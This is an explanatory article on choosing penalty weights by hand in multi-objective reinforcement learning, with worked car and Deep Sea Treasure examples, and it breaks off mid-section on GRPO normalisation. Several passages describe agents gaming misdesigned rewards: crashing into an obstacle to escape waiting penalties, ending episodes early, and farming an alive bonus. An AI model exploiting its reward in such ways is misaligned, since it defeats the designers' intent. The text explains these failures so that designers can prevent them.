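# Setting penalty weights by hand in multi-objective reinforcement learning

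## What a penalty weight is and what it commits the designer to

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Most real tasks involve several concerns. A self-driving car, for example, should reach its destination without hitting anything or throwing its passengers about. But the usual training algorithms accept only a single score, so designers give each unwanted outcome a penalty, multiply each penalty by a number they choose, called the penalty weight, and add everything up into one score. Setting these weights by hand raises three questions: how to choose them, how changing them affects the system's behaviour, and whether they mean what the designer intended.

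### Policies, rewards and returns

Textbooks call the learning program an agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number computed from a formula that the designer wrote beforehand. A penalty is a negative reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one drive from start to destination. Many formulas for the return use a discount factor slightly below one, so that the later a reward comes, the less it counts.

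Most tasks involve chance, so one policy can earn different returns on different drives, and its average, or expected, return is what matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and identifies this as a case of maximising expected utility, a principle from decision theory.

An objective is one of the things the designer cares about, measured separately. With three objectives, each step yields three rewards and each episode three returns. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* that a list of returns, unlike a single return, does not rank all policies from best to worst. One policy may do better than another on safety and worse on comfort, and the list does not determine which of the two is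 preferable.

### Safety, goal and comfort

Engineers who build driving systems and robots commonly sort their requirements into three classes. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, illustrate them with a car on a walled track. The car has one safety requirement, never to touch the walls, and one goal, to complete a lap in bounded time. The other five requirements concern comfort: to keep near the centre of the track, to stay above a minimum speed and below a maximum, to steer at moderate angles and to send smooth commands to the motors. A crash spoils the whole episode, whereas an engineer would give up any of the comfort requirements for a lap without collisions. (Berducci and colleagues build these classes into a reward that follows an order of priority, in place of hand-set weights.)

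Even these few requirements can conflict. A car that stays above the minimum speed and within the comfortable steering angle has a limit on how tightly it can turn, so it will hit the wall on a track with a sharper bend.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same classes in published rewards for autonomous driving, though they call the goal "progress" and add traffic rules as a fourth class. They also found little agreement on how to measure any of them. Some designers apply a fixed penalty for every collision, others apply one that grows with the square of the car's speed, and others penalise a short time to collision before any collision has happened. For comfort, some penalise hard acceleration and others penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Many of the rewards had no comfort term, which is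 the same as giving comfort a weight of zero.

### Three policies and one formula

In its simplest form the combined reward is

total reward = goal − w_s × safety cost − w_c × discomfort

where w_s is the weight on safety and w_c the weight on comfort. This is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, most reinforcement learning methods that merge objectives into one number still use it, because it is simple. Since the return is itself a sum, it makes no difference whether the designer applies the weights at every step or to the totals at the end.

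An invented example shows the arithmetic. A car can learn three policies. Fast drives hard and arrives soonest. Smooth gives up some progress for a safer and gentler ride. Cautious has the lowest safety cost, but it brakes hard to achieve this. The figures are expected returns, with the two costs written as positive numbers. The last column applies the formula with both weights at 1.2.

| Policy | Goal | Safety cost | Discomfort | Total at w_s = w_c = 1.2 |
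|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Smooth | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Cautious | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Smooth has the highest total, so an algorithm that finds the best policy for this reward will return Smooth.

Without weights, no policy in the table is best overall. Fast makes the most progress, Smooth is the most comfortable and Cautious is the safest. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, and none of these three dominates any other. The outcomes that no available policy dominates form the Pareto front. Switching away from one of these outcomes can improve one objective only by worsening another. A fourth policy with a goal return of 6, a safety cost of 3 and a discomfort of 2.5 would not be on the front, because Smooth is better on all three objectives. That policy could not be the best under any positive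 weights, but the choice among Fast, Smooth and Cautious depends on the weights.

### The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate

Multiply every term of the formula by ten, the goal included, and the totals become 28, 34 and 29. Smooth still comes first. The same holds in general: if one policy has a higher expected total than another, it also has a higher one after both totals are ten times as large. Both *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) state the rule that scaling the whole reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. (The rule concerns ordinary maximisation of return. Some training algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour, and there the overall scale does matter, because the bonus does not grow with the reward.)

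A weight of 1.2 has meaning only relative to the other weights, including the goal's own weight, which the formula leaves out because it equals 1. At w_s = 1.2, one extra unit of safety cost cancels 1.2 units of progress. If w_s and w_c are equal, one unit of safety cost counts as much as one unit of discomfort.

Cautious has 1.5 units less safety cost than Smooth and 1.5 units more discomfort. At equal weights these differences cancel, and Smooth scores higher because it makes half a unit more progress. If safety cost counts near-collisions and discomfort counts hard jolts, a designer who set both weights to 1.2 has agreed to accept one more near-collision for every hard jolt avoided, though perhaps the designer only meant that safety and comfort both matter.

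Composite indicators, such as university rankings, have the same problem. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (World Statistical Congress, 2011), Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo explain that weights in a weighted sum measure trade-offs between variables, not the importance of each. If one variable has twice the weight of another, a loss of 0.5 on the first offsets a gain of 1 on the second. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), the longer study behind that paper, observes that developers nevertheless choose weights to reflect importance and present them to the public that way.

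To show how a weight could express importance, Saltelli and colleagues use a method from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares two candidates at a time and gives the full weight of each variable to whichever candidate does better on it, however small the margin. If we apply it to the three policies with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.2, Smooth gets 2.2 points against Cautious, for goal and comfort, and Cautious gets 1.2 for safety. The result would be the same if Smooth had a safety cost of 200. In a weighted sum, Smooth would lose with that safety cost, because the size of every difference counts.

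Decision analysts call such an exchange rate a value trade-off. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines it as how much one must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. Decancq and Lugo (2008), who study indices of well-being, conclude that setting weights reflects value judgements because the weights determine these trade-offs. Setting the weights in a reward function also reflects value judgements, even if the person who wrote it never thought in terms of trades.

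Abouelazm and colleagues relay an example of a severe unintended trade-off. An obstacle blocks the road, and the reward gives the car a small penalty for every moment without progress. A human driver would wait, but the agent may learn to drive into the obstacle because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for a crash. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, while each second at a standstill carries a penalty of 1. If we ignore discounting, the designer has made a crash as bad as 100 seconds of waiting. For any longer blockage, crashing is the better policy under that reward, and a better training algorithm would only find that policy sooner.

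### The tuning loop and the objections to it

Few designers work out these trade-offs in advance. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual procedure with the example of a reservoir that feeds a power station. An engineer sets a large penalty on floods, a reward on power output and a smaller penalty on each period when farmers are short of water, then trains the agent and watches what it does. The engineer adjusts the numbers and retrains until the behaviour looks acceptable. This still seems to be the norm. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) calls trial and error a nearly universal strategy among expert practitioners.

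*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) describes a human expert setting the weights for a racing game agent that had to lap quickly without leaving the track or running out of time. After each round, the expert received a summary of the agent's performance and chose new weights. With the first weights, no runs succeeded and 94% timed out. Over the following rounds, the expert made large changes and performance improved quickly, but it fluctuated more than when a language model proposed the weights.

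Outside driving, *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a more orderly version of this process for a therapy chatbot. The developers gave nine measures of therapeutic skill a weight of 1 each and tuned only the penalty for unsafe replies, trying 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Without a penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often pushed the total reward below zero early in training and made learning unstable. The developers chose 0.1, which kept violations low and preserved the gains in skill. This is a sensible way to get a working system, but it also fixed how much therapeutic skill would offset one violation. The developers' stated reasons were stable training and good results on both measures, and did not include a judgement about that trade-off.

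Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to the loop. They call it semi-blind because the designer sees only the policies produced by the weights tried, and may stop at an acceptable policy that is far worse than the best available. Their evidence is a study of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The original designers used a single combined reward and got acceptable results, but a later team tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies. The repeated training runs also take time and computing power that published papers seldom report, and Hayes and colleagues argue that a method that learns many policies at once may need less of both. Practice has not supported this argument so far. Mone and colleagues, who favour such methods themselves, say that full sets of policies take a lot of computation, and that this is why designers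 usually fall back on a single weighted reward.

The most far-reaching objection is that the loop leaves value choices to engineers. An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir is guessing what the responsible government would prefer and how changing the numbers will alter the agent's behaviour. Doubling the reward for power, for example, may not double the power output. Hayes and colleagues would rather show decision-makers the available policies, with the returns of each, and let them choose. This is an improvement, but returns don't show everything about how a policy behaves. Mone and colleagues constructed a treasure hunt in which a submarine trades the value of the treasure against the time to reach it, and neighbouring policies on the Pareto front send the submarine to opposite sides of the map. If the waters on one side were dangerous or belonged to another state, decision-makers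 could not tell from the returns which policies went there.

A single total also makes decisions hard to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. An agent with one merged score can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate estimates, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and its owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. Designers who train on a weighted sum can recover some of this detail by recording the return for each objective separately, but those records give averages over whole episodes, not the reasons for a single decision.

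Preferences change, but a policy trained for one set of weights still reflects the old preferences. If passengers come to care more about comfort, the designer has to retrain the policy, unless the system already has several policies and can switch between them.

The remaining objection is that no weighted sum can represent some preferences, however carefully the designer chooses the weights. Hayes and colleagues give fairness as one example. Suppose that a designer wants a shared car to serve two passengers and prefers an outcome of 5 for each to an outcome of 10 for one and nothing for the other, whichever passenger gets the 10. The equal split scores higher than giving the first passenger 10 only if the second passenger's weight is larger, and it scores higher than giving the second passenger 10 only if the first passenger's weight is larger, so no pair of weights can represent this preference.

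## How behaviour responds when one weight changes

If training always finds the best policy for its reward, raising the weight on one penalty cannot make the penalised quantity worse, though it may leave it unchanged. The other objectives can change too, even though designers usually expect them to stay roughly the same. A small increase in the safety weight can leave comfort unchanged, improve it or make it much worse, depending on which other policies the agent could have learned.

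### Breakpoints

In the car example, fix the comfort weight w_c at 1 and let the safety weight w_s vary. The totals for the three policies become

Fast: 8 − 4 × w_s

Smooth: 6 − 2 × w_s

Cautious: 4 − 0.5 × w_s

Each policy's total is a straight line in w_s. It starts at the policy's combined score on goal and comfort and falls at a rate equal to the policy's safety cost. Fast starts highest and falls fastest, so Smooth overtakes it at w_s = 1, and Cautious overtakes Smooth at w_s = 4/3.

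| Safety weight w_s | Best policy | Goal | Safety cost | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fast | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 4/3 | Smooth | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 4/3 | Cautious | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The values 1 and 4/3 are breakpoints, where the best policy changes. Changing the weight between them has no effect on behaviour. A designer who raises w_s from 1.05 to 1.3 and retrains will see the car drive the same way and may conclude that the safety penalty hardly matters. Raising it from 1.3 to 1.35 then cuts the safety cost to a quarter and makes the ride two and a half times as uncomfortable.

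The best achievable total at each weight is the height of the highest line, so its graph consists of straight pieces joined at the breakpoints. The graph is also convex, meaning that it bends only upwards. For any two weight settings, the policy that is best halfway between them has a total there equal to the average of its totals at the two settings, and it cannot beat the best policy at either one. The best total at the halfway point is therefore at most the average of the best totals at the two settings. The same argument holds when several weights change at once.

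A policy that is best at two weight settings is also best at every setting on the line between them. Each policy's weighted return changes linearly along that line, so another policy that scores no higher than the first at either end cannot score higher in between. If training runs at two different weights produce the same policy, and it is the best one at both, there is no need to try the weights in between.

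Jumps of this kind occur when the agent has finitely many policies to choose from. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each state, and at least one of those rules is optimal for any weighted sum. If the agent can choose from a continuous range, such as any speed or steering angle, the breakpoints can be so close together that behaviour changes gradually. The convexity and the guarantee about the weight's own objective still hold.

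### What raising a weight guarantees

Suppose policy A is best at safety weight w and policy B is best at a higher safety weight w′, with every other weight unchanged. Let S be a policy's safety cost and R the rest of its total, which here means goal minus weighted discomfort. Each policy is best at its own weight, so

R_A − w × S_A ≥ R_B − w × S_B

R_B − w′ × S_B ≥ R_A − w′ × S_A

Adding the two inequalities cancels every R and leaves (w′ − w) × (S_A − S_B) ≥ 0. Since w′ is larger than w, B's safety cost cannot be higher than A's.

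The guarantee covers only the quantity that the penalty measures, averaged over many episodes. If the safety term counts near-collisions, a higher weight cannot increase their expected number, but it may well increase another danger that the designer forgot to count. A single drive can also have more near-collisions than before.

The first inequality also implies that R_A is at least as large as R_B, because B was not the better choice at the old weight despite its lower safety cost. So when safety improves, the weighted sum of the other objectives cannot improve. With only two objectives, if one improves, the other stays the same or gets worse. With three or more, any of the others can get worse, and some may improve.

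In the car example, the rest of the total falls from 8 to 6 to 4 as the choice moves from Fast to Smooth to Cautious. Each switch lowers it by 2, but the objectives change differently. The first switch reduces the goal return by 3 and discomfort by 1, while the second reduces the goal return by only 0.5 and raises discomfort by 1.5. Discomfort therefore goes from 2 to 1 to 2.5, even though its weight stays the same. A designer who had seen only the first switch might reasonably have concluded that safety and comfort improve together in this task.

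The obvious way to reduce discomfort is to raise the comfort weight, but this can undo the safety gain. At w_s = 1.35 and w_c = 1, the best policy is Cautious. Raising w_c by 5%, to 1.05, moves the w_s breakpoint between Smooth and Cautious from about 1.33 to about 1.38, so Smooth becomes the best policy again. Discomfort falls from 2.5 to 1, but the safety cost rises from 0.5 back to 2. The own-effect guarantee held for both changes, but the designer is back at the policy that prompted the first adjustment.

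The other weights also determine which policies appear. At w_c = 2, Smooth is the best policy for every safety weight w_s from 0.5 to about 2.33. At w_c = 0.5, Smooth is never the best. The best policy changes directly from Fast to Cautious as w_s passes about 1.07, and discomfort only rises. A breakpoint for one weight holds only while the other weights stay the same.

### Why even steps in a weight give uneven steps in behaviour

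Each breakpoint is the ratio of what the agent loses on the other objectives to the safety cost it avoids. Moving from Smooth to Cautious loses 2 units on the other objectives and reduces safety cost by 1.5 units, so the breakpoint is 2/1.5, or 4/3. The task determines these ratios, so they need not be evenly spaced.

Deep Sea Treasure, a small, long-standing test task, makes the calculation easy. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and looks for one of ten treasures on the sea bed. Farther treasures are worth more, each step adds a time penalty of one unit, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. Treasure values differ between versions of the task. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists values from 0.7 to 23.7 for one version. The *Deep-Sea-Treasure* documentation in MO-Gymnasium, a public library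 of test tasks, gives the same maximum and time penalty. On the standard map, the shortest routes to the ten treasures take between 1 and 19 steps.

Let the time weight be w and the treasure weight 1 − w, so that the two add up to 1. The total is then (1 − w) × treasure − w × steps. Suppose that going on to the next treasure brings s units of extra treasure for each extra step. The longer trip pays as long as (1 − w) × s is greater than w, so the breakpoint is at

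w = s / (1 + s)

The table applies this formula to every pair of neighbouring treasures. It adds up the rewards without discounting.

| Treasure value | Steps | Extra treasure per extra step | Time weights at which it is best | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | – | above 0.789 | 21.1% |
| 8.2 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.623 to 0.789 | 16.7% |
| 11.5 | 5 | 1.65 | 0.556 to 0.623 | 6.7% |
| 14.0 | 7 | 1.25 | 0.524 to 0.556 | 3.2% |
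| 15.1 | 8 | 1.1 | 0.500 to 0.524 | 2.4% |
| 16.1 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.467 to 0.500 | 3.3% |
| 19.6 | 13 | 0.875 | 0.412 to 0.467 | 5.5% |
| 20.3 | 14 | 0.7 | only at 0.412, in a tie | 0% |
| 22.4 | 17 | 0.7 | 0.394 to 0.412 | 1.8% |
| 23.7 | 19 | 0.65 | below 0.394 | 39.4% |

Three of the ten policies take up 77% of the weight range. A designer who tried eleven evenly spaced time weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would get the farthest treasure four times and the nearest three times, and would find only six policies. Raising the time weight from 0.1 to 0.3 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the trip from 17 steps to 8 or 9. The treasure worth 20.3 is never the sole best choice, because going from 19.6 to 20.3 and from 20.3 to 22.4 both bring 0.7 per extra step. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* describes all ten policies as discoverable "in principle" with weighted sums,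 but a search may miss this one because it can at best tie with others.

Even when behaviour changes smoothly with a weight, equal increases in the weight can have very different effects. Suppose an agent chooses a speed v and its reward is v − w × v², where w is the penalty weight. The best speed is 1/(2w). Raising w from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the speed from 5 to 2.5, but raising w from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers the speed only from 0.45 to 0.42.

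Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2014), measured the same unevenness in Bountiful Sea Treasure, a version with higher values for most of the treasures. They trained an agent at many weights across the range and recorded which policy it learned at each. Each policy had its own clearly bounded interval of weights, but one policy's interval covered a large part of the range. The size of the treasures probably explains much of this. If the treasure values in the table above were ten times as large, the farthest treasure would be best for every time weight up to 0.867, and the other nine policies would share the remaining 13%.

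A third objective made the mapping from weights to policies much more uneven. Van Moffaert and colleagues added a penalty for water pressure, equal at each step to the submarine's depth, so that the best routes stay in shallow water for as long as possible before diving. The Pareto front still had ten policies, but one of them was best in 95% of the weight space. Trying all of the roughly half a million weight combinations in steps of 0.001 found only seven of the ten. In another three-objective task, where an agent fetches gold and gems, each of the four policies was best in a large region, and the regions were similar in size. How uneven the mapping is therefore depends on the task, and a designer seldom knows this beforehand.

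A task can be designed so that equal steps in a weight change the best policy at roughly regular intervals. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a redrawn map of Deep Sea Treasure on which each policy is best for about 10% of the weights. This holds only at a discount factor of 0.95, and only because the map's designers could calculate all the returns and chose the treasures to fit.

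Because weights are exchange rates, they don't set the percentage of effort that goes to each objective. In *A Novel Adaptive Weight Selection Algorithm for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Brys and colleagues imagine an engineer who sets weights of 0.6 and 0.4, hoping that a wireless network will put 60% of its effort into fast delivery and 40% into saving energy. They cite a 1997 argument by Das and Dennis, from work on weighted sums in engineering optimisation, that choosing weights that produce evenly spread results requires already knowing the shape of the Pareto front. The treasure table supports this, since every breakpoint in it came from the slope of the front.

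Because each policy's weighted return changes linearly with the weight, a search can use fewer training runs than it would by testing evenly spaced weights. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé trained at both ends of the weight range, then at the midpoint, and kept halving only the intervals whose ends had produced different policies. In Bountiful Sea Treasure, this found all ten policies in fewer than 100 training runs, while randomly drawn weights had found eight after 1,000.

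Calculating where the lines cross can be faster than halving. In the car example with w_c = 1, training at w_s = 0 gives Fast and training at w_s = 3 gives Cautious. Their returns show that the two lines cross at 8/7, or about 1.14. Training there gives Smooth, whose line crosses the other two at 1 and 4/3. Two more runs at those values find nothing better, so five runs locate both breakpoints exactly. A doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*, developed Optimistic Linear Support, a general method for building such a set of policies one at a time. It stops after a finite number of runs and at every stage gives a limit on how much a missing policy could still add. The limit holds only if each run finds the best policy or comes within a known distance of it.

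### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Even a perfect search over weights can miss policies on the Pareto front. Suppose the car could learn a fourth policy, Steady, with a goal return of 8, a safety cost of 3 and a discomfort of 1.5. None of the other three policies dominates it, and some designers would want it because it makes more progress than Smooth and is safer than Fast.

Steady never has the highest total, whatever the weights on safety and comfort. Fast and Smooth average a goal return of 8.5, a safety cost of 3 and a discomfort of 1.5, which is half a unit better than Steady on the goal and equal on the rest. Steady's total is therefore always half a unit below the average of the other two totals. At least one of those two must be as high as their average, and so higher than Steady's.

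On a graph of the outcomes, Steady sits in a dent in the front, below the straight line that joins Fast and Smooth. Weighted sums can find only policies in the convex parts of the front, where it bulges outwards. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) calls this a fundamental limitation. Das and Dennis had already described the problem for optimisation in general, and Vamplew and colleagues applied their point to reinforcement learning in 2008.

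The Pareto front of the original Deep Sea Treasure is concave. Its treasure values rise slowly at first and then steeply, so if it is worthwhile for the submarine to go a little farther, it is worthwhile to go all the way. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried ten evenly spaced weights in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014). After the first 200 rounds of training, the agent took only the nearest treasure, worth 1 and one step away, or the farthest, worth 124 and 19 steps away. By the formula above, the breakpoint between the two is at a time weight of 0.872. More closely spaced weights would not have produced the other eight policies on the front.

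Dents also occur in tasks that nobody designed to have them. In one standard test, an underpowered car must rock itself out of a valley, and the three objectives are time, acceleration and reversing. The front contains 470 policies, and Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé report that large parts of it are dented. In a real project, the designer sees only that a tiny change in a weight has caused a large jump in behaviour. There may be no policy in between, or there may be a good one in a dent, and the designer cannot find out which by tuning the weights further.

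Methods that do not combine the objectives into a weighted sum can find policies in concave regions of the Pareto front. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trained a neural network that takes the desired returns as an input, and the network recovered all ten Pareto-optimal policies in the original Deep Sea Treasure. One of the comparison methods found only the two at the extremes.

An older alternative, the Chebyshev function, keeps the weights but changes the formula. It measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and judges the policy by the largest result. In theory, every policy on the front is then best for some set of weights. In the ten-weight experiment, Van Moffaert and Nowé found that this covered about a quarter more of the outcomes than the weighted sum did. But an episode's score is no longer the sum of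 its steps' scores, so standard training algorithms, which rely on that sum, are no longer guaranteed to find a policy on the front. In Bountiful Sea Treasure, where the weighted sum can reach every policy on the front, the Chebyshev function found about seven policies out of ten, and the same weights could produce different policies in different runs. A designer who tunes by hand would lose the orderly intervals that make a weighted sum predictable.

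Choosing at random between policies also removes the dents. If the car tosses a coin before each drive to choose between Fast and Smooth, its expected returns are the averages given above, which dominate Steady. Changing the odds gives the other points on the line between the two policies. With such mixtures allowed, policies in a dent are no longer on the front, and mixing a few policies that weights can reach is enough to produce every point on it.

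This works only if the designer cares about averages. A passenger in the coin-tossing car gets either a fast drive or a smooth one, never the steady drive in between. A coin toss between medical treatments may be unacceptable whatever its average result. The shared car from the fairness example could give each passenger an expected 5 by favouring one of them at random, but on each trip one passenger would still get nothing.

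Weights also cannot set the odds of choosing Fast or Smooth in a mixture of the two. At w_s = 1 and w_c = 1, both policies and every mixture of them have a total of 4, and on either side of that breakpoint one of the pure policies has the highest total. The designer has to set the odds separately or limit the expected safety cost, which can single out one mixture.

### When training does not find the best policy

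All of these results assume that training returns the best policy for the weights. Real training stops after a limited number of trials and may return a policy whose total is only close to the best. Near a breakpoint, that policy can behave very differently from the best one. At w_s = 1.3 and w_c = 1, Smooth has a total of 3.4 and Cautious 3.35, and random variation in the trials can hide the difference of 0.05 and make the algorithm choose the wrong one. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé had this problem even on their small grids, where learning had not always settled at weights near a boundary and some of those weights produced the wrong policy.

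The guarantee about a weight's own objective weakens as well. Suppose each training run may fall short of the best total by up to e. Adding the two inequalities as before, with this allowance in each, gives

S_B − S_A ≤ 2e / (w′ − w)

so the safety cost can now rise after an increase in its weight, and the smaller the increase, the larger the possible rise. In the car example, an algorithm that comes within 0.05 of the best total could return Cautious at w_s = 1.3 and Smooth at w_s = 1.35. The designer would have raised the safety weight and seen the safety cost go from 0.5 to 2. With exact training this could not happen, so a reversal that persists over many test drives is a sign that at least one of the runs missed the best policy. Larger changes in the weight are less exposed to the problem. If the same algorithm trained at 1 and at 2, the safety cost could rise by at most 0.1.

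## Putting the penalties on a common scale

The exchange rate between two penalties does not show how many units of each a typical episode produces or how strongly each penalty affects training. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a collision and 0.05 for each step of discomfort. The ratio of 400 suggests that safety matters far more than comfort, but a trip with 600 uncomfortable steps accumulates a discomfort penalty of 30, as much as one and a half collisions.

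A designer can look for the causes of such mismatches in the order below, beginning with those that need only arithmetic.

### Units

Every weight depends on a unit of measurement. If a designer switches jerk from metres per second cubed to centimetres per second cubed, the penalty becomes 100 times larger unless they divide the weight by 100. Switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies a penalty on squared speed by about 13.

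Some harms have no obvious common unit. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of breaking traffic law, which can lead to fines, hours in court or time in prison. They suspect that designers set weights by trial and error partly for lack of a principled way to compare different units. One solution they propose is to express every outcome as the amount of money people would pay for it, so that the terms need no weights. For deaths, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Someone still has to judge what each outcome is worth, but others can then see that judgement and dispute it.

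Another solution is to scale every objective to between zero and one. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) does this in a driving reward that ranks its objectives in a hierarchy. Scaling makes the weights easier to compare, but it only limits an objective's value at each step, so an objective that stays near one for 600 steps still adds up to almost 600. The designers gave collisions and other events that end the episode a separate weight, which they tuned by trial and error.

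### Events, steps and seconds

The car receives the collision penalty once but the discomfort penalty at every step. At 0.05 per step, discomfort adds up to the collision penalty of 20 after 400 steps. Over a 100-step trip it adds up to only 5, a quarter of the collision penalty, so weights that suit short trips can fail on long ones.

The goal term may be the same for trips of any length. Knox and colleagues discuss a progress measure equal to the share of the route covered at each step, which adds up to 1 on every completed trip. Discomfort, by comparison, would total 5 on the short trip and 30 on the long one. A designer who wants comfort to count equally on both can divide the discomfort penalty by the expected number of steps for the route. Dividing by the actual number would be a mistake, because the agent could then lower the penalty for a rough stretch by adding a long, smooth detour.

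The discomfort total also depends on how long each step lasts. If a step lasts 0.2 seconds, 600 steps are two minutes of driving. An engineer who shortens the step to 0.1 seconds for finer control doubles the discomfort total to 60, while the collision penalty stays at 20. Stating the discomfort penalty per second, here 0.25, and multiplying it by the step duration keeps the total the same. Published work often omits the information needed for these calculations. Of ten papers on learned driving that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the step duration.

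### Discounting

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty one step away counts for 99% of its value, a penalty two steps away for 98%, and so on. A constant penalty p over N steps then has a total, as judged from the start, of

p × (1 − 0.99^N) / (1 − 0.99)

For the 600-step trip, this gives a total penalty of about 5 instead of 30, and the total can't exceed 5 however long the trip is. The penalty for a collision at the last step shrinks from 20 to about 0.05.

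| Discount factor | Discomfort over 600 steps | Collision at the last step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 22.6 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.05 | about 100 |

These are values at the start of the trip. One step before the collision, the penalty is still almost 20, so the agent has a strong reason to brake. Discounting distorts choices made long before the danger, such as taking a smoother route that ends at a risky junction. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty loses half its value every 69 steps, or about 14 seconds if a step lasts 0.2 seconds. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the same factor halves the penalty every 7 seconds, and the designer would need a factor of about 0.995 to keep the half-life at 14 seconds.

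Knox and colleagues write that in tasks with a definite end, the undiscounted total is generally considered the correct measure, and that designers discount mainly because it helps deep learning algorithms find a solution. It therefore makes sense to train with discounting but compare the finished policies on undiscounted totals.

### When ending the episode pays

At the blocked road in the earlier example, the car crashed to stop the waiting penalties from adding up. Whether crashing gives a higher return also depends on the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen only to make training easier. Suppose the car receives a time penalty of 0.05 per step instead of a discomfort penalty. Without discounting, the total penalty is 30 for completing the 600-step trip and 20 for crashing at once, so a reward of 10 for arriving would only produce a tie. With a discount factor of 0.99, the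 time penalty can never add up to more than 5, so completing the trip is better than crashing at once.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* found the same problem in a pendulum-balancing task, where one local optimum was to end the episode as early as possible. The 2019 study recommends either a penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus" for every step the agent keeps going.

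The bonus is one more weight to set. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and compared the results without counting the bonus. The walker did best with a bonus of 1. Without a bonus, the algorithm had trouble finding even a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, the walker collected the bonus and neglected the other terms.

A bonus adds a constant to every step's reward. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) states that adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but this holds only if the agent cannot affect the length of the episode. In the time-penalty example, adding 0.1 to every step turns a loss of 0.05 into a gain of 0.05, so without discounting the car collects more reward the longer it delays its arrival.

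Errors in the training software can have the same effect. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, includes a task with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending or prolonging episodes does well on one version and badly on the other.

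### Effective weight

One objective can dominate training even when the totals look sensible. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts, so a term with the same value in every attempt cannot affect the comparison, however large it is. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the term varies across attempts.

If two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05, their variances are 0.25 and 0.0025, so the first accounts for 99% of the variance of the sum. *Ratings and rankings* traces the term "effective weight" to Stanley and Wang's 1968 work on psychological tests. They defined it as the covariance between a weighted term and the total, divided by the variance of the total. In this example, the effective weights are 0.99 and 0.01. To give both rewards the same influence, the designer would have to make the second weight ten times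 the first.

Perfect training would find the policy with the highest expected weighted sum, no matter how much each reward varies. In limited training, a reward that varies a lot can obscure one that varies little, even if the larger variation is mostly noise.

A low effective weight may simply mean that the agent already avoids the penalized behavior. If a car crashes once in 1,000 trips, more than 99% of batches of eight trips contain no crash, and the collision penalty has no influence on training in those batches. This is a problem if one crash in 1,000 trips is still too many, because the algorithm will rarely have a crash to learn from.

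### Group normalisation in language models

The problem is easy to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer j gets a total reward r_j, the sum of its separate rewards. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

A_j = (r_j − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

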